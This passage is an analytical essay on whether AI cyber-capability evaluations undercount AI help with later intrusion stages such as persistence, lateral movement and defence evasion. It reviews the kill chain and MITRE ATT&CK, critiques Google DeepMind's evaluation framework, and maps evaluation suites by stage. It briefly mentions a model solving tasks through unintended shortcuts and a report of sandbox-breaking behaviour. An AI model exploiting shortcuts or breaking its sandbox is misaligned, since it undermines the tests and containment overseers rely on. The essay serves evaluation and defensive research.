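# Do AI cyber evaluations undercount help with the later stages of an intrusion?

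## The stages of an intrusion and what uplift means

AI cyber evaluations test whether an AI model can attack computer systems or help a person attack them. AI companies run them on new models to judge what safeguards a release needs, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own. Much of the attention has gone to finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. An intruder who has done this often controls only a single machine with little of value on it, and still has to keep that access, avoid the security staff, gain wider permissions and reach more valuable machines. If AI helps with this later work and the tests seldom cover it, the published results understate the danger. Checking whether this is so requires names for the stages of an intrusion and a definition of "help" that a test could measure.

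### An ordinary intrusion

In a hypothetical but ordinary intrusion, a criminal group picks a building-supplies distributor with 400 employees and reads its website and staff profiles to learn who pays the invoices. This stage is called reconnaissance. The group then prepares an email that seems to come from a supplier, with an attachment that gives the group remote control of any computer that opens it.

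A clerk in the accounts department opens the file. Security staff call this initial access, the stage in which an attacker first gets into a target's systems. The group used phishing, but attackers also get in with stolen passwords or through unpatched software flaws. The group now has a foothold, meaning control of a first machine or account inside the target. It controls only the clerk's laptop and has only the clerk's permissions. Everything it does after this belongs to the post-compromise stages.

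The group can easily lose this foothold if the clerk restarts the laptop or changes a password, or if the IT department wipes the machine for an unrelated reason. So the group sets up a way to keep its access through such events (persistence). It also needs a channel for sending instructions to the laptop and getting answers back (command and control). Then it finds out what other machines exist and who runs them (discovery).

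The clerk's account cannot open the customer database, but the group finds an administrator's password on the laptop (credential access) and uses it to gain more rights (privilege escalation). With those rights, it moves from the laptop to a file server, and from there to the machine that holds the database. Moving from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The group then gathers the customer records in one place (collection) and copies them out of the network (exfiltration). A gang that wanted a ransom might also lock the originals.

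Defence evasion, the work of avoiding detection or blocking by security software and staff, continues throughout an intrusion. The distributor has a mail filter and endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that watches individual machines for suspicious behaviour and can block it. Someone also reads the alerts. The group's email has to get past the filter, and its later logins have to look like an administrator's normal activity. An intruder who does this badly may lose the foothold within the hour, even if they are good at everything else.

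### The kill chain and MITRE ATT&CK

Two models of these stages dominate the field. The older one comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin at the US defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The paper draws on intrusions that the company's response team saw between 2004 and 2010. It borrows the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where it names the sequence from finding a target to assessing the effect of a strike. The sequence is called a chain because a failure at any link interrupts the whole process. The paper's version has seven stages, and it concludes that defenders can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of them, since the attacker has to complete them all.

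Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to catch intruders earlier instead of habitually responding only after a compromise, so their model divides the steps before a compromise in more detail than the steps after it. Four of the seven stages end at or before the moment when the intruder's code first runs.

According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the US non-profit research organisation started its ATT&CK catalogue in 2013 for a project on detecting intruders who were already inside Windows networks. The catalogue sorts observed attacker behaviour into tactics, which are goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Its main source is public reporting on real incidents. The tactics have no set order and need not all occur in one intrusion, because an intruder's goals change along the way.

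The table pairs each kill chain stage with the nearest of the 15 tactics that MITRE currently lists for corporate networks. The matches are approximate because the two models divide the same events differently.

| Kill chain stage | What the intruder does | Nearest ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches a target | Reconnaissance |
| Weaponization | Builds remote-access software into something deliverable | Resource Development |
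| Delivery | Gets it to the target | Initial Access |
| Exploitation | Triggers the code, through a flaw or through a user | Initial Access, Execution |
| Installation | Sets up lasting access on the victim's machine | Persistence |
| Command and control | Opens a channel for giving instructions | Command and Control |
| Actions on objectives | Does what the intrusion was for | Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |
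| (no stage of its own) | Hides from defences or disables them | Stealth, Defense Impairment |

Seven ATT&CK tactics fall within the last stage of the kill chain. One is lateral movement, which Hutchins and colleagues treat as a possible aim in itself, since some intruders may want the first machine only as a way to reach others. In the distributor's case, lateral movement was the hard part in the middle of the intrusion, not the aim. The definitions of the kill chain's seven stages don't mention privilege escalation. An evaluator who maps a set of tests onto the kill chain can therefore cover every stage without including a task in which a model moves between machines. Mapping the same tests onto ATT&CK would leave the lateral movement column empty.

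ATT&CK also introduces a distortion, because its categories differ greatly in size. In version 16.1, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, counted 44 techniques in the evasion tactic, 31 in discovery, 20 in persistence and nine in lateral movement. These counts reflect how many distinct methods analysts have catalogued, not how hard a stage is or how much depends on it, so a score that counts techniques will make lateral movement look minor.

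Defence evasion is also where recent versions of the catalogue differ most. Until April 2026 it was a single tactic, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes as the techniques intruders use to avoid detection "throughout their compromise". MITRE also listed techniques from other tactics there if they helped to subvert defences. MITRE split the tactic in two in version 19, according to its *Updates* for April 2026. It defines Stealth as blending in with legitimate activity while leaving the defensive systems intact, as the group at the distributor did when it made its logins look like an administrator's. Defense Impairment means breaking security tools so that defenders cannot see, or cannot trust, what is happening, and would have included switching off the EDR software.

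Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026 and kept the 15 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026 count 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under them. The release also added techniques that involve AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

These changes affect comparisons between studies. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorted the activity of accounts banned by the AI company Anthropic, using version 18, which has 14 tactics. That version was current until 27 April 2026, according to MITRE's *Version History*. The paper's figure for defence evasion therefore combines hiding with sabotage, and the techniques must be sorted again before anyone can compare it with a version 20 figure. Customers of the security company Elastic have to do much the same work, according to its *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*. Guru and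 colleagues also complained, four months before version 20 appeared, that the catalogue had no entry for an AI agent that links many stages together without a human in between. In what follows, "defence evasion" covers both of the new tactics.

### What counts as help

The usual word for AI's contribution is uplift: the difference AI access makes to what an attacker achieves, compared with the same attacker without it. Where the outcome is a plain success or failure, this becomes

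uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

where both probabilities refer to the same kind of attacker, the same kind of target and the same amount of time. The subtraction is important. An attacker without AI still has search engines, published tools and criminal suppliers. A professional who already succeeds nine times in ten can gain ten percentage points at most. A beginner who nearly always fails could gain far more, provided they can follow the advice. There is no single uplift figure for a model, only a figure for a model and a type of attacker.

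Autonomous capability is what a model achieves on its own in a test. Evaluators usually measure it with capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks or cyber ranges. A CTF task is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where attacks can be run safely. Measuring uplift instead requires a comparison, most directly between people who attempt a task with the model and similar people who attempt it without the model.

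A model's autonomous capability can be higher or lower than its uplift would suggest. A model may score high by completing tasks unaided, yet give close to no uplift to a competent attacker who could already do them with free software. Or it may fail every task in a range and still explain to a beginner why their last three attempts went wrong. But high autonomous capability does set a minimum for uplift to unskilled people, because a beginner who can simply start an AI agent and leave it to work has at least the agent's own chance of success. This holds only if the beginner can get the agent running and the model does not refuse.

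Uplift also takes two forms, which *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls capability uplift and throughput uplift. Capability uplift is a gain in skill, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift is a gain in speed and scale. Suppose a group breaks into one in ten of the targets it attempts, and AI lets it attempt thirty a month instead of ten. The group would go from about one victim a month to about three, but a trial that measured success per attempt would show no uplift, because the group's skill is unchanged. Throughput uplift seems likely in post-compromise work, because much of that work, such as reading through files and working out who administers what, is more slow than difficult.

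The limiting stage of an intrusion is the one where improvement would most raise the attacker's chance of success or lower the cost of the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who argue that current evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence, use the similar idea of a bottleneck, a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. A bottleneck is usually the limiting stage, but not always. For example, writing a new exploit is very hard, but an attacker who can buy a stolen password may never need to write one.

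### Three ways to undercount a stage

The claim that evaluations undercount the later stages could mean any of three things. They are easy to confuse, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

A suite has a coverage gap when none of its tasks requires a given stage of an intrusion. Anyone can check for this by comparing the task list with the ATT&CK tactics, without running a model. If every task ends when the model reads a hidden string on one machine, for example, the suite doesn't test lateral movement.

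A realism gap is harder to see from the task list, because the tasks do require the stage, but only on a network without defences. Measuring how much this matters takes experiments, ideally running the same task with security software on and then off. A test without defences may overstate what a model can do alone, because a model that crosses an undefended range easily may fail in a defended one. The same test would also miss any help the model could give a human intruder with staying hidden, because nothing in it tries to detect intruders.

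A weighting gap exists when the tests include the stage, perhaps even with realistic defences, but evaluators give its results too little weight for how much the stage matters. To show this, one has to know how evaluators combine separate results into a verdict on a model, and which stages limit real attackers. No evaluation of a model shows which stages limit attackers, so that information has to come from incident records or from people who investigate or carry out intrusions.

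A gap of any kind makes an undercount possible but does not prove that there is one. If AI were no help with persistence, for example, a suite that did not test persistence would have a coverage gap but would not undercount AI's help.

### What follows if every stage has to succeed

An example with invented numbers makes the weighting question more concrete. Suppose an intruder must get through four stages, and their chances of getting through each one, once they reach it, are 50%, 90%, 60% and 40%. The chance that the whole attack works is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.108, or about 11%.

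| Stage | Success rate | Overall success if this stage never failed | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothold | 0.5 | 0.216 | 2.0 |
| Persistence | 0.9 | 0.120 | 1.11 |
| Lateral movement | 0.6 | 0.180 | 1.67 |
| Reaching the objective | 0.4 | 0.270 | 2.5 |

Raising one stage's success rate from p to q multiplies the overall success rate by q/p, so the largest possible multiplier is 1/p. An AI that perfected the last stage would give this intruder an uplift of 16 percentage points (0.270 − 0.108), while one that perfected persistence would give about one. Because the post-compromise stages in this example include both the one with the most room for improvement and the one with the least, "post-compromise" is too broad a category to call limiting or not limiting as a whole.

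AI also may not help most at the stage with the most room for improvement. If a model could lift the foothold rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and the final rate only from 0.4 to 0.5, it would multiply success by 1.8 at the first stage and by 1.25 at the last. Initial access would then be the right stage to test, even though the last stage has the lowest success rate. Because small gains compound, a model that raised every rate by 10% (0.5 to 0.55, 0.9 to 0.99 and so on) would multiply overall success by 1.46, though a test of any single stage would show only a small gain.

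Averaging the stages' success rates hides most of this. The average of the four rates is 0.6. Raising the last stage's rate to 1 increases the average by 25%, to 0.75, but increases the chance of a successful attack by 150%. If lateral movement became impossible, the average would still be 0.45, but the attack would never succeed. There can still be good reasons to add scores rather than multiply them. Guru and colleagues note that traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. They chose a sum for their own risk score so that partial warning signs, such as working malware with no known victim, would stay visible. They accept that, as a result, their scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

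The figures so far leave out the chance that a defender notices the intrusion. Suppose the intruder takes ten steps inside the network, each with a 5% risk of detection. The chance of going unnoticed throughout is 0.95 to the power of ten, or 60%. If better evasion cuts the risk to 2% a step, the chance rises to 82%. If the four success rates came from a network without defences, and any detection ends the attack, overall success falls from 10.8% to 6.5% at the higher risk and 8.8% at the lower. Better evasion therefore raises the intruder's overall success by over a third without improving any of the four stages, and a test on a range without defences could not have measured this gain. The effect grows with the number of steps. Over twenty steps, the chances of going unnoticed are 36% and 67%, so the same reduction in risk nearly doubles success.

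### What the independence assumption hides

All of this treats the stages as independent, assuming that the rate at one stage does not depend on who the intruder is or what has happened so far. In real intrusions it depends on both, and ignoring this causes errors in both directions.

Attackers who are skilled at one stage of an intrusion tend to be skilled at the others. If half of attackers are experts who pass each of two stages 90% of the time, and half are beginners who pass each 10% of the time, the average pass rate is 50% at both stages. Multiplying those averages predicts that 25% of attacks succeed, but 41% do, because most attackers who pass the first stage are experts, who are likely to pass the second too. Multiplying average rates can therefore give the wrong overall success rate even when each average is accurate.

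The route can also vary. If the clerk's laptop had held the customer records, the group would have needed no lateral movement, and the product in the example would have risen from 0.108 to 0.18.

Hutchins and colleagues describe adversaries who attempt one intrusion after another, adjusting each time. An intruder with three independent tries at a foothold, each with a 0.5 chance of success, gets one 87.5% of the time. Perfecting that stage would then multiply overall success by only 1.14, instead of the 2 it would be with a single try. Once the intruder is inside the network, a clumsy attempt to reach the next machine can lose them the foothold as well. If attempts are easy to repeat from outside but not from inside, the simple product of stage probabilities makes initial access look more limiting than it is. This supports the worry that evaluations undercount help with later stages, although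 how strongly depends on how often real defenders react.

Defenders also learn from an intruder's repeated attempts. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the group repackages the same exploit and gets past the earlier detection, but another defence stops it. By June the defenders have protections at every stage from weaponization to command and control. On this account, even a very good new exploit is of little use to an intruder who reuses tools the defender already recognises.

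Reused tools also make the detection figures less reliable. Depending on whether the security software recognizes the intruder's tool, it may raise an alarm at the first step or miss all ten. In the extreme case, where the ten 5% risks are a single risk, the intruder goes unnoticed 95% of the time instead of 60%. The figures can also err in the other direction, because two faint signals that an analyst would ignore separately may together prompt an investigation.

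## Google DeepMind's case that later stages are overlooked

The claim that AI evaluations neglect the later stages of an intrusion comes mainly from the framework that Rodriguez and colleagues published in March 2025. Three of them restated it for a general audience a few weeks later in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), writing that existing evaluations often overlook evasion and persistence, areas where AI could be particularly effective.

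The paper bases its claim that AI is especially useful for evasion and persistence mainly on an expert survey and one model's results on fifty tasks. The survey is mostly evidence against that claim, and the task results are too weak to outweigh it.

Rodriguez and colleagues base their argument that evaluations overlook these stages on the usual formats of AI cyber tests. Most are quizzes on security knowledge or CTF tasks with a single target machine, whereas an intruder in a company network can explore many connected machines. The researchers mention exceptions, including benchmarks for privilege escalation on Linux. They also write that their own benchmark revealed the neglect of evasion and persistence, but a model's results on fifty tasks only give information about that model. Their evidence for a coverage gap is an informed reading of other people's tests, and they don't count how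 many tests cover each stage.

### A price index for attacks

The framework starts from the economics of crime and espionage. Finding an unknown software flaw can take specialists months, and demands like this have kept less capable attackers out. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger from AI is a sudden fall in the cost of a stage that used to be costly. They define cost as the time, labour and expertise a stage requires, and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. To track such falls, they adapt the way statisticians measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of typical purchases. Their basket contains types of attack, and they assess the cost of each stage.

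To fill the basket, the authors drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, recorded by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and on a separate collection of incidents. They chose attack types by estimated harm and by likelihood, and based likelihood on how known, well-resourced hacking groups from more than 20 countries had used AI. Seven types made the list:

- phishing
- malware
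- denial of service, which means flooding a service with traffic until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker
- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in the browsers of a site's visitors

The 12,000 records are limited as evidence about uplift because they don't show whether the AI helped. They show only what people tried to get from AI, in cases where Google could see and recognise the attempt.

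The list of attack types also leans towards the start of an intrusion. Phishing, SQL injection and zero-day exploits are mostly ways of getting in, and a denial-of-service attack needs no intrusion at all. This affects the next step, the search for bottlenecks, in which the paper lists the hard parts of six of the seven types, using reconstructions of real attacks from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm. The list for malware includes evading detection, persistence, and command and control, but none of the six lists names lateral movement or privilege escalation. The paper stresses elsewhere that tests should cover attacks across several machines, and some of its tasks simulate a network, but the bottleneck lists give no reason to rank movement between machines above anything else.

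The fifty tasks came from a private library at Pattern Labs, a testing company now named Irregular, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data. Google DeepMind then used the results to estimate how much AI might cut an attacker's costs at each kill chain stage for each type of attack. A heatmap of these estimates is meant to show defenders where to spend money first.

Read as a price index, the calculation is simple. If a stage makes up a share s of an attack's cost, and AI cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction r, then

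fall in total cost = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₇r₇

with one term for each of the seven stages. AI can never save more at a stage than the stage cost in the first place, so the shares matter a great deal. The fractions are hard to get from test results. A model that solves 40% of the tasks for some skill might save an attacker 80% of the labour, if the attacker can easily see which attempts worked, or almost none, if checking takes as long as doing the job.

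### What ten specialists estimated

The shares come from a survey in the paper's appendix. Rodriguez and colleagues picked thirteen attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm. The attacks included Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks of 2017, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and large data thefts from Target, Equifax and Marriott.

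Ten offensive security specialists at Google each assessed two of the attacks. For every stage, they received a detailed description of what the attackers had done and achieved, then estimated the working days and direct expenses that a median security expert at Google would need to repeat it without AI. Seven attacks got two estimates and six got one. Specialists who had assessed the same attack read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. A second specialist commented on each estimate for the other six attacks.

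The researchers converted working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck in an attack if it took at least 10% of the attack's estimated resources.

| Kill chain stage | Average share of resources | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |
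| Exploitation | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |

At that salary, weaponization took about five months of one person's time. Installation, the stage closest to persistence, took less than a week and was the cheapest of the seven. The three stages that follow a foothold (installation, command and control, and actions on objectives) together make up about 27% of the total.

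These figures fit poorly with the paper's conclusion. Under the price index, an AI that halved the cost of all three later stages would cut the cost of an attack by about 14%, compared with 18% for an AI that halved the cost of weaponization alone. A tester who trusted the survey and had money for one more set of tasks would choose tasks on building malware and exploits, which evaluators already test heavily.

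### Whether the survey and the conclusion can both be right

Leaving out one outlier, the SolarWinds campaign, makes the conflict worse, because the combined share of the three later stages falls to about 21%. In that campaign, intruders tampered with a software company's updates to reach its customers. Without it, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the average share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11.0%, and the average cost drops from $525,000 to $16,500. The stage shares add up to roughly 100%, so they must be averages over all thirteen attacks. The share for SolarWinds itself is therefore 13 × 17.6 − 12 × 11.0 = 96.8%, which means the specialists put almost the whole cost of that campaign in its last stage.

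Adding up dollars gives a very different result from averaging percentages, which counts every attack equally, however large. If the dollar averages also cover all thirteen attacks, the three later stages account for $551,000 out of $837,000, or 66%. Without SolarWinds, which no more than two specialists priced, their share falls to about 13% at most. Whether to leave SolarWinds out depends on which attackers an evaluator is worried about, because patient work inside many networks at once is typical of a well-funded spy agency but not of a criminal gang.

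The kill chain may count some later work under earlier stages. It has no stage for defence evasion, so the work of making malware hard to detect probably falls under weaponization. Some work on lateral movement probably does too, since the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya built in the ability to spread from machine to machine before releasing them. The paper's chart of the techniques in its tasks puts a technique for gaining extra privileges under delivery and one for stealing credentials inside a network under exploitation. If the specialists sorted costs in a similar way, the true share of post-compromise work is higher than 27%. But counting all of delivery and exploitation as post-compromise work would raise the share only to 45%, so the later stages could reach a majority only if they also account for part of weaponization.

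This explanation fits evasion better than persistence. The weaponization figure could easily include a resource-intensive effort to get past security software, which a malware-writing test would miss if no security software were running. Persistence, or setting up lasting access, has its own stage, and the specialists judged that it takes few resources.

A more serious problem is that the survey priced labour and left out the risk of getting caught. The specialists costed attacks that had worked, along routes somebody else had already found. Their figures include nothing for networks explored in vain or for intrusions that ended at the first alert. An attacker who fails half the time has to pay for two attempts per success, so the relevant figure is

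expected cost of a successful attack = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attempt costs $100,000 and the intruder takes ten steps inside the network, each with a 5% risk of detection, as in the earlier example. About 60% of attempts go undetected, so each success costs about $167,000. AI that did all of the weaponization at no cost would cut this by 36%, to $107,000, while AI that removed the risk of detection would cut it by 40%, to $100,000, even if it saved no labour at any stage.

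A stage can therefore cost little and still be the one that limits the attack. The example shows only that this is possible. It assumes that a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, although an intruder caught early spends less and may be able to reuse some of the tools. The result also depends heavily on the defenders' skill. If the risk of detection were 2% per step, perfect evasion would save 18%, half as much as free weaponization would. The survey contains no detection rates, so it doesn't show which case is closer to reality.

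The choice of a median Google expert also affects the results, though the direction is less clear. Moving quietly through a corporate network may be routine for such an expert and impossible for a beginner, but a beginner could not have written Stuxnet either. The choice would support the paper's conclusion only if the gap between experts and ordinary criminals were wider in the later stages than in weaponization, and the survey did not cover ordinary criminals. It included estimates of the least that a sophisticated adversary would need, but those don't measure this gap.

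Criminals also buy much of what the survey assumed an expert would build. If weaponization were free, the three later stages' share of the total cost would rise from 27% to 42%. Those stages may well be the largest expense for a gang that rents its malware. Stuxnet and the other attacks in the sample are a poor guide to how such a gang spends its money.

For these reasons, the survey doesn't refute the claim about evasion and persistence. It measured the cost of success for skilled people, whereas the claim is about where attackers fail or could use help. The survey doesn't support the claim either, so the remaining evidence is the task results.

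### What one model did on fifty tasks

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model that is now long out of date. They set it up as an agent that could run one command per turn, with 30 turns per task. The model solved 11 of the 50 tasks: both trivial ones, which the authors call "strawman" tasks, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, with 12 solved, six of them easy and none hard.) The model often mistyped commands or repeated small variations of a failed idea. The authors concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

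The model solved 40% of the operational security tasks, which involved avoiding detection and attribution and adapting to circumstances. It solved 30% of the malware development tasks, 11.11% of the reconnaissance tasks and 6.25% of the vulnerability exploitation tasks. Google DeepMind interpreted the high score for operational security as a sign that the model was moderately effective at helping attackers keep their access unnoticed.

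The percentages are based on very few tasks. If each task belongs to only one group, only one division of the fifty tasks fits both the percentages and the total of 11 solved: six of 15 in operational security, three of 10 in malware development, one of nine in reconnaissance and one of 16 in exploitation. If the model had been equally likely to solve any task in operational security or exploitation, a gap this wide between the two would arise only about 4% of the time. The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the operational security tasks may well have been easier.

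The model's operational security score could reflect easier tasks rather than a special talent for hiding. Across the whole benchmark, the model solved all of the trivial tasks, half of the easy ones and a seventh of the medium ones. If the 15 operational security tasks were the two trivial ones, six easy ones and seven medium ones, it would solve 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 at those rates, exactly as many as it did. If the 16 exploitation tasks were half medium and half hard, it would solve fewer than two. This division is invented, but it is consistent with the paper's totals, and the paper's separate results by skill and by difficulty cannot rule it out.

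Sorting the tasks by difficulty label would only partly help. The labels rest on expert judgement and comparison with public tasks, so a "medium" evasion task may not be as hard for a person as a "medium" exploitation task. Google DeepMind suggests that the model may have done better at operational security because those tasks depend less on typing long sequences of commands without error. If so, the 40% reflects an early model's typing errors, and the advantage should shrink as models make fewer of them.

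Even with perfectly matched tasks, the results would measure what the model can do on its own, not how much it adds to what a user can do (uplift). Suppose a model solves 40% of evasion tasks and 10% of exploitation tasks. If its user could already do the evasion work alone but did not know how to write an exploit, the model would be more useful for exploitation.

The case for persistence is even weaker. The paper lists three skills under operational security (discovery evasion, attribution evasion and adaptation), and none of them is keeping access through a restart or a clean-up. Yet its advice for defenders describes the same group of tasks as covering persistence. The 40% may include some persistence tasks, but readers can't work out a success rate for persistence from it.

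### How Google has used the framework since

The method has stayed in use longer than the results. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases its model of cyber risk on the same kind of estimate. One or two specialists estimated the cost of each stage of more than ten major attacks, and Google then judged how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly advises companies to look for bottlenecks in cyber operations where AI could provide meaningful uplift.

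Google also kept the fifty tasks and retired its other cyber tests, which it said added little. It says the tasks cover four skills: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security, which it defines as staying hidden during and after an operation. The tests behind Google's release decisions therefore explicitly cover evasion. Persistence and lateral movement are not among the four skills, although some tasks may still require them.

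By November 2025 the hard tasks could measure little further progress, because Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's specialists counted them because they judged the model capable of the proper solution. The improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash is real, but its size is hard to judge because Google gave Gemini 3 Pro better tools and 75 attempts at each task, compared with 10 to 30 for the 2.0 models. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a model that succeeds 3% of the time would have a 46% chance of solving a task in 20 attempts and a 90% chance in 75.

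The result put Gemini 3 Pro over Google's alert threshold, which is set to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level". For cyber, that level means giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google decided that the model was still below the critical level, partly because it completed none of 13 new tasks from the same supplier. These tasks simulate whole attacks and cover all seven types in the framework. In one example, the model has to research the target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit another flaw.

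The new tasks partly close the coverage gap that Rodriguez and colleagues criticized, because a model can no longer pass by breaking into one machine. But since only complete attacks count, a model that was very good at evasion but failed at the first exploit would score zero, the same as a model that was bad at every stage. The first model might still be a great help to a human intruder who could manage the exploit without it. The actual score of zero suggests that in late 2025 linking the stages was much harder for a model than doing them one at a time, but it doesn't show at which stage the attempts failed.

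Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card from February, reports stronger cyber performance than Gemini 3 Pro's. Like its predecessor, the model passed the alert threshold but stayed below the critical level. Cost remains a small part of the assessment. In a mode that reasons for longer, the model did considerably worse once testers accounted for the cost of the extra computing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, again treats cybersecurity as a misuse risk. The Gemini 3 Pro report breaks its task results down by difficulty and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card gives only an overall finding, so neither shows whether the early lead in operational security lasted once the models stopped mistyping commands.

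## Which attack stages the evaluation suites test

Of the thirteen suites compared below, ten require a model to break into something, four require it to move between machines, and only one requires it to keep its access. This is a rough count, based on public suites and on the makers' descriptions of others. Rodriguez and colleagues did not count which tests cover which stages of an intrusion.

### The coding rule

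Each suite gets one of three codes for each stage. "Required" (R) means the suite has at least one task that a model cannot solve without going through the stage. "Possible" (P) means the stage may occur in a solution, or the public description is unclear about whether it can. Every other stage is "absent" (–). The rule is generous, because a suite with a single persistence task among hundreds gets the same code as a suite devoted to persistence.

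Taking control of a vulnerable program in a test container counts as initial access, because an intruder could use such an exploit to get into a company, even though the test doesn't include a company. Crashing the program does not count. Data theft means finding an organisation's data and getting it out. Reading a hidden string is not enough, because every CTF task would then count as data theft. If a suite gives marks for partial progress, only full marks count as a solution.

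The map has two more columns. "Own score" lists the stages that have separate published results. If a suite tests only one stage, its total counts as that stage's score. "Defences" records whether security software or staff could notice or block the model. It excludes built-in program protections that make exploits harder to write, because these don't detect intruders. An asterisk marks a private suite, known only from its maker's description.

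### Suites that test one program or machine at a time

Cybench consists of 40 CTF tasks. UC Berkeley's CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, by Tech Jack Solutions' count, all based on real flaws in open-source software. The model gets a program's code from before the developers fixed the flaw and has to reproduce the flaw. ExploitGym, its successor, starts with a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model has to build a working exploit.

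AI companies report results from suites like these in system cards, the documents on testing and risk that they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, drops CyberGym as saturated, meaning that scores had come too close to the maximum to be informative. It reports four capability tests:

- ExploitGym, with 869 tasks (an earlier research post by Anthropic gives 898)
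- ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps
- OSS-Fuzz, an in-house test in which the model looks for flaws in 228 open-source projects and begins to turn them into exploits
- Firefox 147, developed with Mozilla, in which the model builds exploits from 50 categories of crash in an old version of the browser

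All four test a model's ability to find or exploit flaws in software. So does CVE Rediscovery, another in-house test, which measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, found 89.6% of them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar collection, its "narrow suite". According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models have to identify and exploit weaknesses in self-contained setups. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, up to 12 hours, and uses the results to track the length of the tasks models can complete.

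### Suites with a network or a whole campaign

Irregular, the company that supplied Google DeepMind's fifty tasks, described three of the challenge types in its library in 2025. Vulnerability challenges require the model to find and exploit a weakness. Evasion challenges require it to complete a task without alerting a monitoring system such as EDR. Network attack simulations give it an objective in an environment of several devices. A model passes a challenge by producing a hidden string, as in a CTF.

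Irregular's newer suite, *CyScenarioBench*, tests longer operations. Researchers study real incidents and turn the attackers' decisions into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions each step depends on. They build new networks around these trees. Each test covers a single task, a path of several steps, or a full campaign with more than one possible route. Some scenarios include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive.

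Irregular reports in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that OpenAI and Anthropic both use its tests. Google's thirteen whole-attack tasks also came from Irregular. They may overlap with CyScenarioBench, so the map doesn't give them a separate row.

AISI's two cyber ranges are small company networks without defences, and the model already has access when it starts. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines several kinds of test. Its range exercises also simulate networks and require privilege escalation and lateral movement.

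AgentCyberRange, built at Fudan University, has the widest coverage of the suites (Liu, Dai and colleagues, *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, 2026). It includes 15 web applications with 110 vulnerabilities and eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 43 lie on an attack path and 113 are decoys. The researchers list the techniques each network requires, which makes this row the easiest to code.

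### The map

| Suite | Initial access | Privilege escalation | Credential access | Lateral movement | Persistence | Defence evasion | Command and control | Data theft | Own score | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | R | P | P | – | – | – | – | – | None | No |
| CyberGym | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | None | No |
| ExploitGym | R | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | None | No |
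| ExploitBench | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Initial access | No |
| OSS-Fuzz* | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Initial access | No |
| Firefox 147* | R | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Initial access | No |
| CVE Rediscovery* | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | None | No |
| AISI narrow suite* | R | P | P | – | – | – | – | – | None | None described |
| Irregular's task library* | R | P | P | P | P | R | P | P | Initial access, evasion | In evasion tasks |
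| CyScenarioBench* | R | P | R | R | P | P | P | P | None | Yes |
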